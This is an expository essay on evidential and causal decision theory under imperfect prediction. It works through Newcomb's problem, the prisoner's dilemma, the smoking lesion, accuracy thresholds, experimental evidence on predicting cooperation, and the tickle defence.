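# Evidential and causal decision theory when behaviour can be predicted, but imperfectly

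## Newcomb's problem and the two ways of valuing an act

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when she is unsure what each act will lead to. The usual rule is to choose the act with the highest expected value, which is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both follow this rule but differ over which probabilities to use. Under EDT, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing it, so an act is valued more highly if it is evidence of good things, whether or not it causes them. Under CDT, she should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences, so evidence of good things she cannot influence does not add to an act's value.

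Evidential and causal decision theory recommend the same act in most decisions, because an act is usually evidence of a good result only when it helps to produce that result. The theories disagree when the act and the result are correlated for some other reason. In the standard example, somebody has predicted the agent's choice and already acted on the prediction.

### The boxes and the two arguments

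William Newcomb, a physicist in California, thought of the example around 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it at a party through a mutual friend, the mathematician David Kruskal, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick published it in 1969, remarking that almost everyone finds the answer obvious but that people divide about evenly over what it is.

An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor examined her and forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. She knows all of this except the forecast. Suppose the predictor gets 90% of one-boxers right and 90% of two-boxers right.

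| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) spells out some conditions that usually go unstated. Once the boxes are ready, the agent has ample time to think and may well change her mind, but nothing she thinks at that stage can alter the contents. She plays once and cares only about the money, so she has no reputation to build for later rounds. Nothing she knows about herself gives her reason to think that the predictor's accuracy in her case differs from the stated accuracy.

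The argument for taking only the opaque box is based on the predictor's record. Most people who take only that box find $1,000,000 in it, and most people who take both boxes find it empty. The agent has no reason to think she is an exception, so she will probably get $1,000,000 if she takes one box and $1,000 if she takes both.

The argument for taking both boxes is that doing so pays $1,000 more in each column of the table. If the million is already there, taking both yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not there, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Two-boxing therefore dominates one-boxing. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, by Wolfgang Schwarz, adds an imaginary friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. Whatever the friend saw, she would advise taking both. The agent can work this out without hearing from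 her, and it seems odd to act against the known advice of a friend who has all the facts.

In his later lecture *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, Nozick said that one of these arguments must go wrong somewhere, and that a solution should identify where, not just choose between them.

### Where the theories divide

Dominance arguments sometimes fail. Schwarz gives the example of a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that either way she will have had more fun if she does not study. Suppose passing is worth 1 to her if she studied and 5 if she did not, and failing is worth −8 if she studied and −2 if she did not. Not studying is then better whether she passes or fails. But if she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not, studying has an expected value of 0.1 and not studying −0.6. Her argument fails because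 whether she passes is not independent of whether she studies.

"Independent" can mean two things here. A state of the world is probabilistically independent of an act if learning that the agent performed the act would not change the state's probability. It is causally independent if the act has no influence on it. Passing the exam depends on studying in both senses, so both theories reject the student's reasoning. The prediction in Newcomb's problem is causally independent of the choice but not probabilistically independent of it. A dominance argument requires probabilistic independence according to EDT and causal independence according to CDT.

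The formula for EDT uses conditional probability. The probability of a state S given an act A, written P(S | A), is the probability that both hold divided by the probability that A holds. In plain words: throw out every case in which the agent does not perform A, and ask in what share of the remaining cases S is true. The evidential value of an act is then

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S),

where u is the worth of the outcome and the sum runs over the possible states. Richard Jeffrey built his decision theory of 1965 on this quantity. In Jeffrey's *Decision* it appears as the "desirability" of an act, and it measures how welcome the news would be that one was going to perform it. With money standing in for worth, Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, work out the values at 90% accuracy:

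V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

Robert Stalnaker proposed the causal alternative in 1972, in a short letter that appeared in print as Stalnaker (1980), *Letter to David Lewis*. He replaced P(S | A) with the probability of the statement "if I were to do A, S would come about". The philosopher David Lewis later put the same idea in a form that is easier to calculate with, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets beside several equivalents. Let each K be a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her present acts. Then

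U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A and K).

Under CDT, the agent weights outcomes by her unconditional probabilities for the hypotheses, rather than by probabilities conditional on the act. Newcomb's problem needs only two hypotheses: the million is in the box, or it is not. Call the agent's probability for the million q. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more. If she thinks the two forecasts are equally likely, q is 0.5 and the causal values are $500,000 and $501,000. The predictor's accuracy can affect q but not the $1,000 difference, so under CDT the agent takes both boxes however accurate the predictor is.

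Statisticians make the same distinction between observing and intervening. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, models a situation as a list of equations, each of which gives the value of one variable in terms of its causes. Intervening on an act means replacing the equation that normally determines it with a chosen value and leaving the other equations unchanged. An EDT agent maximises E(U | A = a), the average utility among those who in fact do a, while a CDT agent maximises E(U | do(a)), the average utility if something outside the system set everyone's act to a. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's earlier state of mind presumably causes both her choice and the forecast. Observing that she one-boxes is therefore evidence about that state of mind and about the forecast, but if something outside the system made her one-box, her act would not be evidence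 about either.

Stalnaker thought that the difference settled the matter. Someone who one-boxes because of what one-boxing indicates is changing the evidence while knowing that the facts will stay the same, and Stalnaker wrote that "only an ostrich" would see a reason in that. He accepted the odd-looking consequence that an agent who has just two-boxed, rationally in his view, should now bet that she has not won the million.

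EDT has its own attractions. Schwarz points out that it needs no notion of cause, which philosophers have found hard to define, and that it lets an agent simply pick the act she would be happiest to learn she was going to perform. It also has the odd-looking consequence that she should sometimes pay to avoid information. Suppose someone will show her the contents of the opaque box before she chooses unless she pays $100,000. Once she has seen inside, she will take both boxes whatever is there, and the predictor will probably have foreseen this, so under EDT she should pay.

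Nozick tested both arguments by varying the small prize. The dominance argument applies equally when the transparent box holds one cent, yet few people would then take both boxes. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the evidential argument implies that the agent should leave the transparent box even when it holds $979,000, and few people are comfortable with that either. He concluded that nobody should place absolute confidence in either argument. His examples show more directly that most people's confidence in the arguments changes with the size of the small prize, which neither argument alone would lead one to expect.

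### The prisoner's dilemma as two Newcomb problems

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that Newcomb's problem is the same problem as the prisoner's dilemma, which is more common than predictors with boxes. In his version, two separated prisoners each decide whether to take $1,000 or leave it. If a prisoner leaves it, the other receives $1,000,000.

| | Partner leaves the $1,000 | Partner takes the $1,000 |
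|---|---|---|
| Agent leaves the $1,000 | Agent $1,000,000, partner $1,000,000 | Agent $0, partner $1,001,000 |
| Agent takes the $1,000 | Agent $1,001,000, partner $0 | Agent $1,000, partner $1,000 |

The agent's own payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem in every cell, but her million now depends on what her partner does instead of on a forecast of what she will do. Lewis argued in steps that this difference is not essential. The forecast need not come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. Nobody has to make a forecast at all, provided that whether she gets the million depends on some process that could be used to make one. A good process would be to build a replica of the agent, put it in the same predicament and watch what it does. Replicas can be better or worse, and the most readily available one is another person in the same position, here her partner.

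By Lewis's calculation, with these payoffs the two theories conflict even if the partner is a poor replica, as long as the agent thinks the partner is slightly more likely than chance to choose as she does. If she thinks the partner is no more likely than chance to do so, she should take the money on either theory.

The familiar version with prison terms works the same way. Schwarz supposes that an agent who confesses gets five years if her partner also confesses and goes free if the partner stays silent. If she stays silent, she gets eight years if her partner confesses and one year if the partner stays silent too. Confessing gets her a shorter sentence whatever her partner does, so under CDT she confesses. If she is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does, her expected sentence is 4 years if she confesses and 2.4 if she stays silent, so under EDT she stays silent.

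The discussion so far assumes that the two players meet only once. Schmidtz and Wright note that when the same two people play repeatedly, one player's cooperation can cause the other's, so a causal reasoner has reason to cooperate too.

### The smoking lesion

Opponents of EDT often prefer a medical example, because people are more likely to have firm views about disease than about predictors. In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher urged scientists to take seriously the idea that smoking does not cause lung cancer, and that an inherited condition both inclines people to smoke and gives them cancer. Smoking does cause lung cancer, but philosophers kept Fisher's hypothesis as a thought experiment and called the condition a lesion.

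Jeffrey's figures make it concrete. Suppose that 30% of people have the lesion, that 90% of those who have it smoke, and that 50% of the others do. Cancer strikes 20% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it, whether they smoke or not. In a population of 2,000 the numbers are these:

| | Smokers | Smokers with cancer | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 540 | 108 (20%) | 60 | 12 (20%) |
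| No lesion | 700 | 7 (1%) | 700 | 7 (1%) |
| Everyone | 1,240 | 115 (9.3%) | 760 | 19 (2.5%) |

Smokers get cancer almost four times as often as non-smokers, although within each row smoking makes no difference to the risk. Suppose an agent does not know whether she has the lesion, and assigns a value of 1 to the pleasure of smoking and −100 to cancer. The evidential value of smoking is 1 − 9.3 = −8.3, and that of abstaining is −2.5, so under EDT she abstains. To calculate the causal values, she uses the population-wide cancer risk of 6.7% for both acts, because nothing she does now can change whether she has the lesion. The causal value of smoking is −5.7, and that of abstaining is −6.7, so under CDT she smokes.

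Most people side with CDT here. Giving up a pleasure to avoid a symptom of a disease looks like a mistake when doing so won't affect whether the disease comes. Nozick used a similar case in 1969, which Schmidtz and Wright retell. Joe's father is either Stu, who died of a heritable disease linked to a taste for academic life, or Tom, who did not. Nozick thought it would be wild for Joe to give up an academic career because athletes are less likely to be Stu's sons.

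However, the example counts against EDT only if the correlation makes smoking new evidence for the smoker. Defenders of EDT reply that a smoker who notices her urge to smoke already has the evidence that smoking would give her.

### Why it matters that the predictor can fail

In many versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is infallible. Two of the four outcomes in the payoff table then never occur, and the choice seems to be between $1,000,000 and $1,000. Some theorists hold that one-boxing is obviously right in that case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry disagrees, arguing that an agent who gets the million would still have done better by taking both boxes.

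An infallible predictor also raises puzzles that have little to do with valuing acts. If no agent could ever depart from the forecast, we may wonder whether she has a choice at all, or whether her choice causes the earlier forecast. Backward causation would end the dispute, because one-boxing would then help to produce the million and a follower of CDT would one-box too. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have a similar effect, because it would have to simulate the agent's thoughts in full. If a simulated person is conscious, an agent facing the boxes cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation whose choice determines whether the million is in the box, so CDT gives her a reason to take only one box.

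None of this arises with a predictor who is wrong one time in ten. All four outcomes happen, the agent can prove the forecast wrong, and ordinary regularities in human behaviour might be enough to explain the success rate. But the philosopher Arif Ahmed wrote in 2014 that even the 90% version of the problem "never has faced and never will face any real person". Neal replies that present-day methods could produce predictors accurate enough for EDT and CDT to recommend different acts, and that the obstacles are cost and ethics.

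A fallible predictor's overall accuracy can be misleading. If 95 people in 100 take both boxes, a predictor who always forecasts two-boxing is right 95% of the time, yet the forecast has no connection with the choice and the two theories agree. The relevant figures are the probabilities of each forecast given each act. Jeffrey noticed a problem when the reverse probabilities are also fixed, so that 90% of the people expected to one-box do so, and likewise for two-boxing. It then follows that the agent is exactly 50% likely to one-box, before she has begun to deliberate. He took this as a sign that Newcomb problems are badly posed. A version that leaves the reverse probabilities open, as the one above does, avoids this objection.

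When the predictor is fallible, much of the disagreement between EDT and CDT depends on questions that people can investigate. The first is whether agents ever face correlations like these that are strong enough to matter and that persist after the agents account for what they know about themselves. If they do, the second is whether natural selection, or repeated play against predictors who learn, would favour followers of EDT or followers of CDT. The third is how much weight intuitions about the boxes deserve as evidence, given that thoughtful people have opposite ones.

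## How accurate a predictor must be, and how accurate real ones are

Under EDT, an agent should leave the small prize when the correlation between her choice and the forecast is strong enough. The required strength depends only on the relative size of the two prizes. For the usual sums the threshold is low, and psychologists have measured the accuracy of some human predictors well enough to compare it with that threshold.

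### The threshold

Call the small prize s and the large prize L. Let a be the probability that the predictor expected one-boxing given that the agent one-boxes, and let b be the probability that the predictor expected one-boxing given that she two-boxes. A one-boxer gets L with probability a and otherwise nothing. A two-boxer gets s for certain, and L on top of it with probability b. So

V(one box) = aL

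V(both boxes) = bL + s

One-boxing has the higher evidential value when aL > bL + s, which rearranges to

a − b > s/L.

The left side is the hit-rate difference, h, and the right side is the payoff ratio. An agent who follows EDT one-boxes exactly when h is larger than the payoff ratio, and one-boxing is then worth hL − s more to her. Schwarz's textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the expected values for a predictor who is 95% accurate about both one-boxers and two-boxers: 950,000 for one-boxing and 51,000 for two-boxing. Here h is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so hL − s is 0.9 × 1,000,000 − 1,000 = 899,000, which matches the difference between those two values.

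If the predictor is equally good at recognising one-boxers and two-boxers, a is the accuracy p and b is 1 − p. Then h = 2p − 1, and the condition becomes

p > 1/2 + s/(2L).

With a large prize of $1,000,000, the thresholds are:

| Small prize | Payoff ratio | Accuracy above which EDT one-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| $100,000 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| $500,000 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

With the usual prizes, then, a predictor needs to be right only one more time in 2,000 than a coin toss would be. Only the ratio between the prizes matters. Johnson's slides *Newcomb's Paradox* (2025) offer €1,000 and €10,000, which require the same 55% accuracy as $100,000 and $1,000,000. The formula also explains Nozick's odd figure of $979,000. A predictor who is 99% accurate has an h of 0.98, so under EDT the agent should leave the small prize if it is below $980,000. If the two prizes are equal, no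 predictor is accurate enough, because h cannot exceed 1.

EDT can recommend one-boxing even when the predictor is wrong about most one-boxers. Suppose it expects one-boxing from 30% of the people who one-box and from 10% of those who two-box. It is wrong about 70% of the one-boxers, but h is 0.2, so under EDT the agent should leave any sum below $200,000.

These figures assume that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last. For most people, a thousand dollars matters more if they would otherwise get nothing than if they have just won a million, and this raises the required accuracy. If the worth of money grows with the square root of the amount, the threshold rises from 0.5005 to about 0.508 when the small prize is $1,000, and from 0.75 to about 0.81 when it is $500,000.

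The same condition applies to the smoking lesion. Here s is the pleasure of smoking, L is the badness of cancer, and h is the difference between the cancer rates of smokers and non-smokers. In Jeffrey's figures that difference is about 0.068 and the payoff ratio is 0.01, so the agent abstains under EDT. If she enjoyed smoking seven times as much, she would smoke under either theory.

### Why accuracy does not change the answer under CDT

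Under CDT, the predictor's accuracy never changes the advantage of two-boxing, but it affects how much the agent expects to win. Suppose she is sure that she will take both boxes. With a 90% accurate predictor, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the million is there, so one-boxing is worth $100,000 to her and two-boxing $101,000. With a 99% accurate predictor, the values fall to $10,000 and $11,000, so she still takes both boxes.

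One might try to make accuracy matter to CDT by redrawing the payoff table, with "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong" as the two states:

| | Forecast is right | Forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act dominates in the new table. If the forecast is equally likely to be right whichever act she performs, weighting the columns by p and 1 − p gives the same threshold as before. But CDT requires states that the agent cannot influence, and she can influence whether the forecast is right. If the predictor expected one-boxing, she makes the forecast right by taking one box and wrong by taking both. A follower of CDT therefore has to use the original table.

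A case by the philosopher Isaac Levi, which Johnson quotes, has the same probabilities as Newcomb's problem but a different causal structure. Two urns each hold 100 opaque boxes. In the first urn, 10 boxes contain $1 million, and in the second, 90 do. Before the agent chooses, a demon draws one box at random from each urn. She may take the box from the first urn together with a transparent box holding $1,000, or only the box from the second urn. These options have expected values of $101,000 and $900,000, the same as the evidential values in Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor. Under both EDT and CDT, however, she should leave the $1,000, because her choice determines which opaque box she receives. Whether the theories disagree depends on whether the act causes the better odds or is only evidence of them.

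### Accuracy and information

If 90% of people two-box, a predictor that always forecasts two-boxing is 90% accurate, but it cannot tell one-boxers from two-boxers at all. Its a and b are both zero, and so is h. In the same population, a predictor that recognises 60% of the one-boxers and 80% of the two-boxers has an overall accuracy of only 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 80% = 78%. But because it can partly tell the two groups apart, its h is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, which is enough for EDT to recommend leaving behind almost $400,000.

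Another easy mistake is to use the probability of the act given the forecast where EDT needs the probability of the forecast given the act. Suppose that a predictor has examined 1,000 people, with these results:

| | Took one box | Took both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor expected one-boxing | 90 | 10 |
| Predictor expected two-boxing | 90 | 810 |

An agent following EDT has to calculate h from the columns. The predictor expected one-boxing from 90 of the 180 one-boxers (50%) and from 10 of the 820 two-boxers (about 1%), so h is 0.49. The rows show that 90% of the predictor's forecasts of each kind were right, and using those figures instead would wrongly give an h of 0.8. If the small prize is $500,000, the agent should take both boxes, but the mistaken value of h would lead her to take only one.

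To convert a published accuracy into h, we need to know how common each choice was and how often the predictor forecast it. Let c be the share of people who made one of the two choices. Let "chance accuracy" be the share of forecasts that would have come out right if the predictor had made the same number of each kind but assigned them to people at random. Then

h = (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (2c(1 − c)).

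When people split evenly between the choices, chance accuracy is 50% and h is twice the accuracy minus one. A predictor that is right 60% of the time then has an h of 0.2, whether it uses a conversation, a brain recording or a statistical model.

### The similar-player dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma between similar people, the partner takes over the predictor's role, and what matters is how likely she is to choose as the agent does. Suppose each player gets 0.9 if both cooperate and 0.6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Let m be the probability that the partner matches the agent's choice, whichever it is. Then

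V(cooperate) = 0.9m

V(defect) = 0.6m + 1 × (1 − m) = 1 − 0.4m

Cooperation has the higher evidential value when 1.3m > 1, so m must exceed about 0.77. A CDT agent defects at every value of m, because defecting yields 0.1 more if the partner cooperates and 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 more if the partner defects.

The threshold varies a good deal from one dilemma to another. Write R for the payoff when both cooperate, P when both defect, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. The general condition is then

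m > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)).

Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, list the payoffs from six experiments in which students played such games for money. One was a 1993 experiment by Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan. The table sets some of these games beside the other dilemmas:

| Dilemma | R | S | T | P | Matching needed under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
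| Lewis's version, in dollars | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 0.5005 |
| Schwarz's prison terms, in years | −1 | −8 | 0 | −5 | 0.67 |
| Frank, Gilovich and Regan, in dollars | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Similar players | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.77 |
| Later studies by Sparks and colleagues, in Canadian dollars | 2.25 | 0 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.84 |

Lewis gave his prisoners the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, which is why he could say that even a poor replica makes the theories conflict. In laboratory games, the theories conflict only if the partner is a fairly good replica.

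The matching probability can differ between the two acts, and then h alone does not settle what EDT recommends. Suppose, in the case of the similar players, that the partner has a 10% chance of cooperating if the agent defects. EDT then recommends cooperating if the partner's chance of cooperating is above 71% given that the agent cooperates, which is an h of 0.61. If the partner has a 50% chance of cooperating with a defector, the threshold rises to 89%, but this is an h of only 0.39. A weaker correlation is enough in the second case because defecting gains less against a cooperator than against another defector. This complication does not arise in Newcomb's problem, because the small prize adds the same amount whether or not the large prize is there.

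### Levi's objection to relying on the record

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the probabilities, but in the story she has only the predictor's record. Schmidtz and Wright, following Jeffrey, use that record to fill in a table of the probability of each forecast given each act. Levi objected to this step because a past success rate describes other people's choices and does not fix the probability that the next forecast, about this agent, will be right.

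The objection is correct as a point of logic. A predictor who was right about 900 people in 1,000 could be no better than a coin toss at predicting the next person. The people in the record may have chosen in a hurry while the agent has thought for a week, or the predictor may have picked subjects who were easy to read. The philosopher Andrew Irvine went further in a 1993 passage that Johnson quotes, holding that Newcomb's problem is no longer a paradox about rationality once we stop treating past frequency as "an infallible guide to probability".

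Evidentialists reply that the agent does not need an infallible guide. EDT uses her own degrees of belief, and a long record is good evidence about the next case unless she has reason to think her case is different. We rely on such records when we trust a weather forecaster or a medical test. A short record should count for less. One way to allow for this is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to it. If the predictor has been right about 9 one-boxers out of 10 and 9 two-boxers out of 10, the rule puts each probability at 10/12 instead of 9/10. The hit-rate difference falls from 0.8 to 0.67, which is still far above what the usual prizes require.

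The agent may also doubt that the 90% record applies to her. Suppose her degree of belief that it does is r, and she thinks that if it does not, her choice is no evidence about the forecast. If her choice would not change r, her h is 0.8r. For a small prize of $1,000, EDT then recommends one-boxing if r is above 0.00125, or one chance in 800. The threshold rises to 0.125 for a small prize of $100,000 and to 0.625 for $500,000. So Levi's doubt makes little difference with the usual prizes, but it could easily change her choice when the small prize is half as large as the large one. Irvine's conclusion is too strong, because the fallibility of records alone does not make an agent nearly certain that this one is irrelevant.

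Johnson also reports a diagnosis that one-boxers and two-boxers are describing different games. On this account, one-boxers hold fixed the probability of each forecast given each choice, and think they control only how likely they are to one-box. Two-boxers suppose that the predictor has no power over how the choice depends on the forecast. This may explain why some people misunderstand each other, but it cannot be the whole dispute, because an agent who follows CDT can accept every conditional probability in the story and still take both boxes.

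### Forecasts after a face-to-face meeting

Some of the best evidence about real predictors comes from people who guess whether someone they have just met will cooperate. Frank, Gilovich and Regan put 99 strangers into groups of three. Each group talked for 30 minutes, knowing that a prisoner's dilemma would follow. Each player then predicted what the other two would do, which produced 198 predictions. The predictions beat chance, even though anyone who planned to defect had a reason to seem cooperative during the conversation.

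Sparks and colleagues tried to extend this result but found no sign of it in their first study, which had 60 participants. In a closer replication with 84 people and a third study with 158, the predictions were better than chance. They then pooled their three studies with the original and two earlier replications, by Jeannette Brosig in 2002 and by Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt in 2012. In all six, students talked in small groups or pairs for 10 to 30 minutes before an announced game.

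The measure of success was an odds ratio, which is the odds that a player predicts cooperation from someone who cooperates, divided by the odds that she predicts it from someone who defects. An odds ratio of 1 means that predictions and choices are unrelated. The pooled odds ratio was 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. It would be the same if calculated from the odds of cooperation given each prediction, so confusing the two calculations would not change the result.

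An odds ratio does not fix h, but it does limit it. For a given ratio, h is largest when the predictor is equally accurate about both kinds of people, and that maximum is

(√OR − 1) / (√OR + 1).

An odds ratio of 2.19 gives a maximum h of 0.19, which corresponds to predicting cooperation from about 60% of cooperators and 40% of defectors. The ends of the confidence interval give maximum values of 0.07 and 0.31. The true figure is probably somewhat below the maximum, because the players predicted cooperation too often. For example, if they predicted it from 70% of defectors, the same odds ratio would imply that they predicted it from 84% of cooperators, and h would be 0.14.

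The studies' results differed by more than sampling error would explain, so the pooled figure is an average over different situations. Brosig's data give a maximum h of 0.23, and the three new studies give roughly zero, 0.19 and 0.33. In the study with the highest figure, players' decisions did not stay secret, so concern for reputation, which Newcomb's problem rules out, may have affected their choices. Without that study, the pooled odds ratio is 1.99 and the maximum h is 0.17. But the researchers also removed players who openly promised to defect. Their partners correctly predicted defection in all known cases, so a predictor who is free to use promises would do better.

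Raw accuracy can be misleading. In the first study, players who already knew each other made correct predictions 70% of the time, which was below the chance accuracy of 74.5% for that group.

### Forecasts from small talk

In these experiments everyone knew about the game while they were talking. In Newcomb's problem, the agent often doesn't know about the prediction when it is made. In Schwarz's version, for example, a demon scans her brain the night before without her knowledge. An agent who knows that someone is judging her can try to influence the forecast, and CDT gives her a reason to do so.

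*Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013) reports an experiment closer to this story. The experimenters put 105 students in same-sex groups of three strangers, who chatted for 10 minutes without knowing that a game would follow. Each student then received $3 for each of the other two and could keep it or transfer it to that person. The experimenters doubled any money transferred. Afterwards the students guessed what the others had done and earned $1 for each correct guess.

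The students transferred the money in 66% of cases. Of 206 guesses about how a partner had treated the guesser, 109 were right, compared with 108.1 expected by chance, so h was about 0.01. Guesses about how the other two had treated each other were slightly less accurate than chance, with 112 right compared with 116.5 expected, so h was about −0.05.

Two further groups watched the conversations on video. Seventy viewers who learned about the game only afterwards made 228 correct guesses out of 409, against 210.4 expected by chance. Their h was about 0.10, and their advantage over chance narrowly missed statistical significance. All of the advantage came from the 29 viewers who watched people of the opposite sex, which the researchers had not predicted. Another 35 viewers knew about the game before they watched, and their h was about 0.03.

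In 87% of cases, the students themselves guessed that a partner had made the same choice towards them as they had towards the partner. If they had been right, EDT would have recommended cooperation, because in this game partners' choices need to match only more than 75% of the time. But the students' guesses were no better than chance. Since those guesses mostly copied their own choices, the real correlation between partners' choices was probably weak. People can easily believe that they are in a similar-player dilemma when they are not.

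The guessers made little use of two better clues. Manson and colleagues found that students were more likely to cooperate if they grew up in richer neighbourhoods or faced a more attractive partner. How a student had treated the other partner was a much stronger clue. Among 88 students, 54 cooperated with both partners, 28 with neither and 6 with only one. A predictor who saw one of a student's choices and forecast that the other would be the same would expect cooperation in 108 of the 114 cases where the student cooperated (95%) and in 6 of the 62 cases where the student defected (10%), which gives an h of 0.85.

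### Which payoff ratios real predictors reach

Multiplying each h by $1,000,000 gives the largest small prize that an agent should leave under EDT, if she faced such a predictor and regarded herself as typical of the people in the study:

| Basis of the forecast | h | Largest small prize to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced game, partner's guess | 0.01 | $10,000 |
| Unannounced game, video viewers who knew about it beforehand | 0.03 | $30,000 |
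| Unannounced game, video viewers who did not | 0.10 | $100,000 |
| Announced game, six studies pooled | at most 0.19 | $190,000 |
| Same person's choice towards another partner | 0.85 | $850,000 |

The rows for the unannounced game are very uncertain. For the partners' guesses, a rough 95% confidence interval for h runs from −0.13 to 0.15, even if we ignore that each student guessed twice. So we cannot tell from the experiment whether an agent following EDT should leave $100,000 or take both boxes for a cent. With the usual prizes, hardly any experiment could settle this, because showing that an h of 0.001 is different from zero would require about two million people making each choice.

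The pooled result for announced games is clearer, because even the lower end of its confidence interval is far above a payoff ratio of 0.001. If strangers could forecast one-boxing as well as they forecast cooperation, half an hour's conversation would be enough for EDT and CDT to recommend different choices with the usual prizes. That supports Neal's view that real predictors could be good enough. However, no one in these experiments was asked to forecast a choice between boxes, and people may reveal how kind they are more readily than how they reason about dominance.

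The same predictors are well short of the accuracy at which EDT would recommend cooperation in the games the students were actually playing. In Frank, Gilovich and Regan's payoffs, defecting always adds $1 and the partner's cooperation is worth $2, a ratio of 0.5. Even if each player cooperated with exactly those people she expected to cooperate, an h of 0.19 would be too low, and EDT would recommend defection, as CDT does.

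This fits the abstract *Real-Life Newcomb Problems*, which argues that cases where the theories disagree are rare and that we can often deal with them by changing other parts of the problem's description. Weak correlations between people's choices and other people's forecasts do not seem rare. It is probably less common for someone to offer a prize that depends on such a forecast and is at least five times what the agent would give up.

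Only the forecast based on a student's other choice has an h high enough for a payoff ratio of 0.5. But the student also knows that other choice, and once she takes it into account, she may learn nothing new about the forecast from her next choice.

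## Whether the correlation survives what agents know about themselves

A predictor can be right about most people and still give a particular agent no reason to take only one box. Suppose it knows nothing about anyone except which of two equally large groups they belong to. In the red group 80% of people one-box, and in the blue group 20% do. The predictor expects one-boxing from everyone in the red group and two-boxing from everyone in the blue group. For 1,000 people, the results are:

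| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Red group (million in the box) | 400 | 100 |
| Blue group (box empty) | 100 | 400 |

80% of the one-boxers and 20% of the two-boxers find the million, so h is 0.6. Under EDT, an agent who does not know her group should one-box if the small prize is less than $600,000.

If she knows that she is in the red group, she knows that the million is there. Everyone in that group finds it, including the 100 people who take both boxes. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 to her and two-boxing $1,001,000. In the blue group the values are $0 and $1,000. Her h is zero in either group, so she takes both boxes under EDT as well as under CDT. Her group screens off the correlation, because once she knows it, her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction.

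But she may have to know her group very well. If she is 90% sure she is in the red group, deciding to one-box should raise her confidence to 97%, and deciding to two-box should lower it to 69%. Her h is then 0.28.

| Confidence that she is in the red group | h |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 |
| 75% | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.28 |
| 99% | 0.036 |
| 99.9% | 0.0037 |

If the small prize is $500,000, EDT recommends taking both boxes once the agent is 75% confident. With the usual $1,000, she must be about 99.97% sure. A low payoff ratio allows the theories to disagree even when the predictor is poor, but it also means the agent needs more self-knowledge before they agree again.

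### The tickle defence

In the early 1980s Jeffrey and the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent always knows enough about herself to break the correlation. Their argument is called the tickle defence, after an imaginary agent who feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once she has noticed whether she feels it, her choice gives her no further evidence about the contents. Real agents have no such tickle, but Eells thought they have a substitute in the "metatickle", a full description of their own beliefs and desires.

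In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) formalizes the argument. Let C be a common cause of the agent's act A and of the state S that she cares about, and let T be the metatickle.

1. In a rational agent, C can influence the act only through her beliefs and desires. Given those, the act is equally likely with or without C, so P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C).
2. The agent knows T. By her own probabilities, then, P(A | C) = P(A | not C).
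3. Probabilistic independence is symmetrical, so P(C | A) = P(C | not A).
4. The act is correlated with S only because of C. If the act is no evidence about C, it is no evidence about S either, and P(S | A) = P(S).

The two theories now give every act the same value.

We can show this by adding an urge to smoke to Jeffrey's figures for the smoking lesion. Suppose that 90% of people with the lesion have the urge and 10% of the others do, and that 95% of people with the urge smoke and 45% of people without it do, which reproduces Jeffrey's smoking rates of 90% and 50%. The cancer rate is then 16.1% among people with the urge, whether they smoke or not, and 1.9% among people without it. An agent who notices the urge gets the bad news before she decides. For her, smoking is worth 1 − 16.1 = −15.1 and abstaining −16.1, so she smokes under EDT too. She has to be about 99.3% sure that she has the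 urge, but a strong urge is easy to notice.

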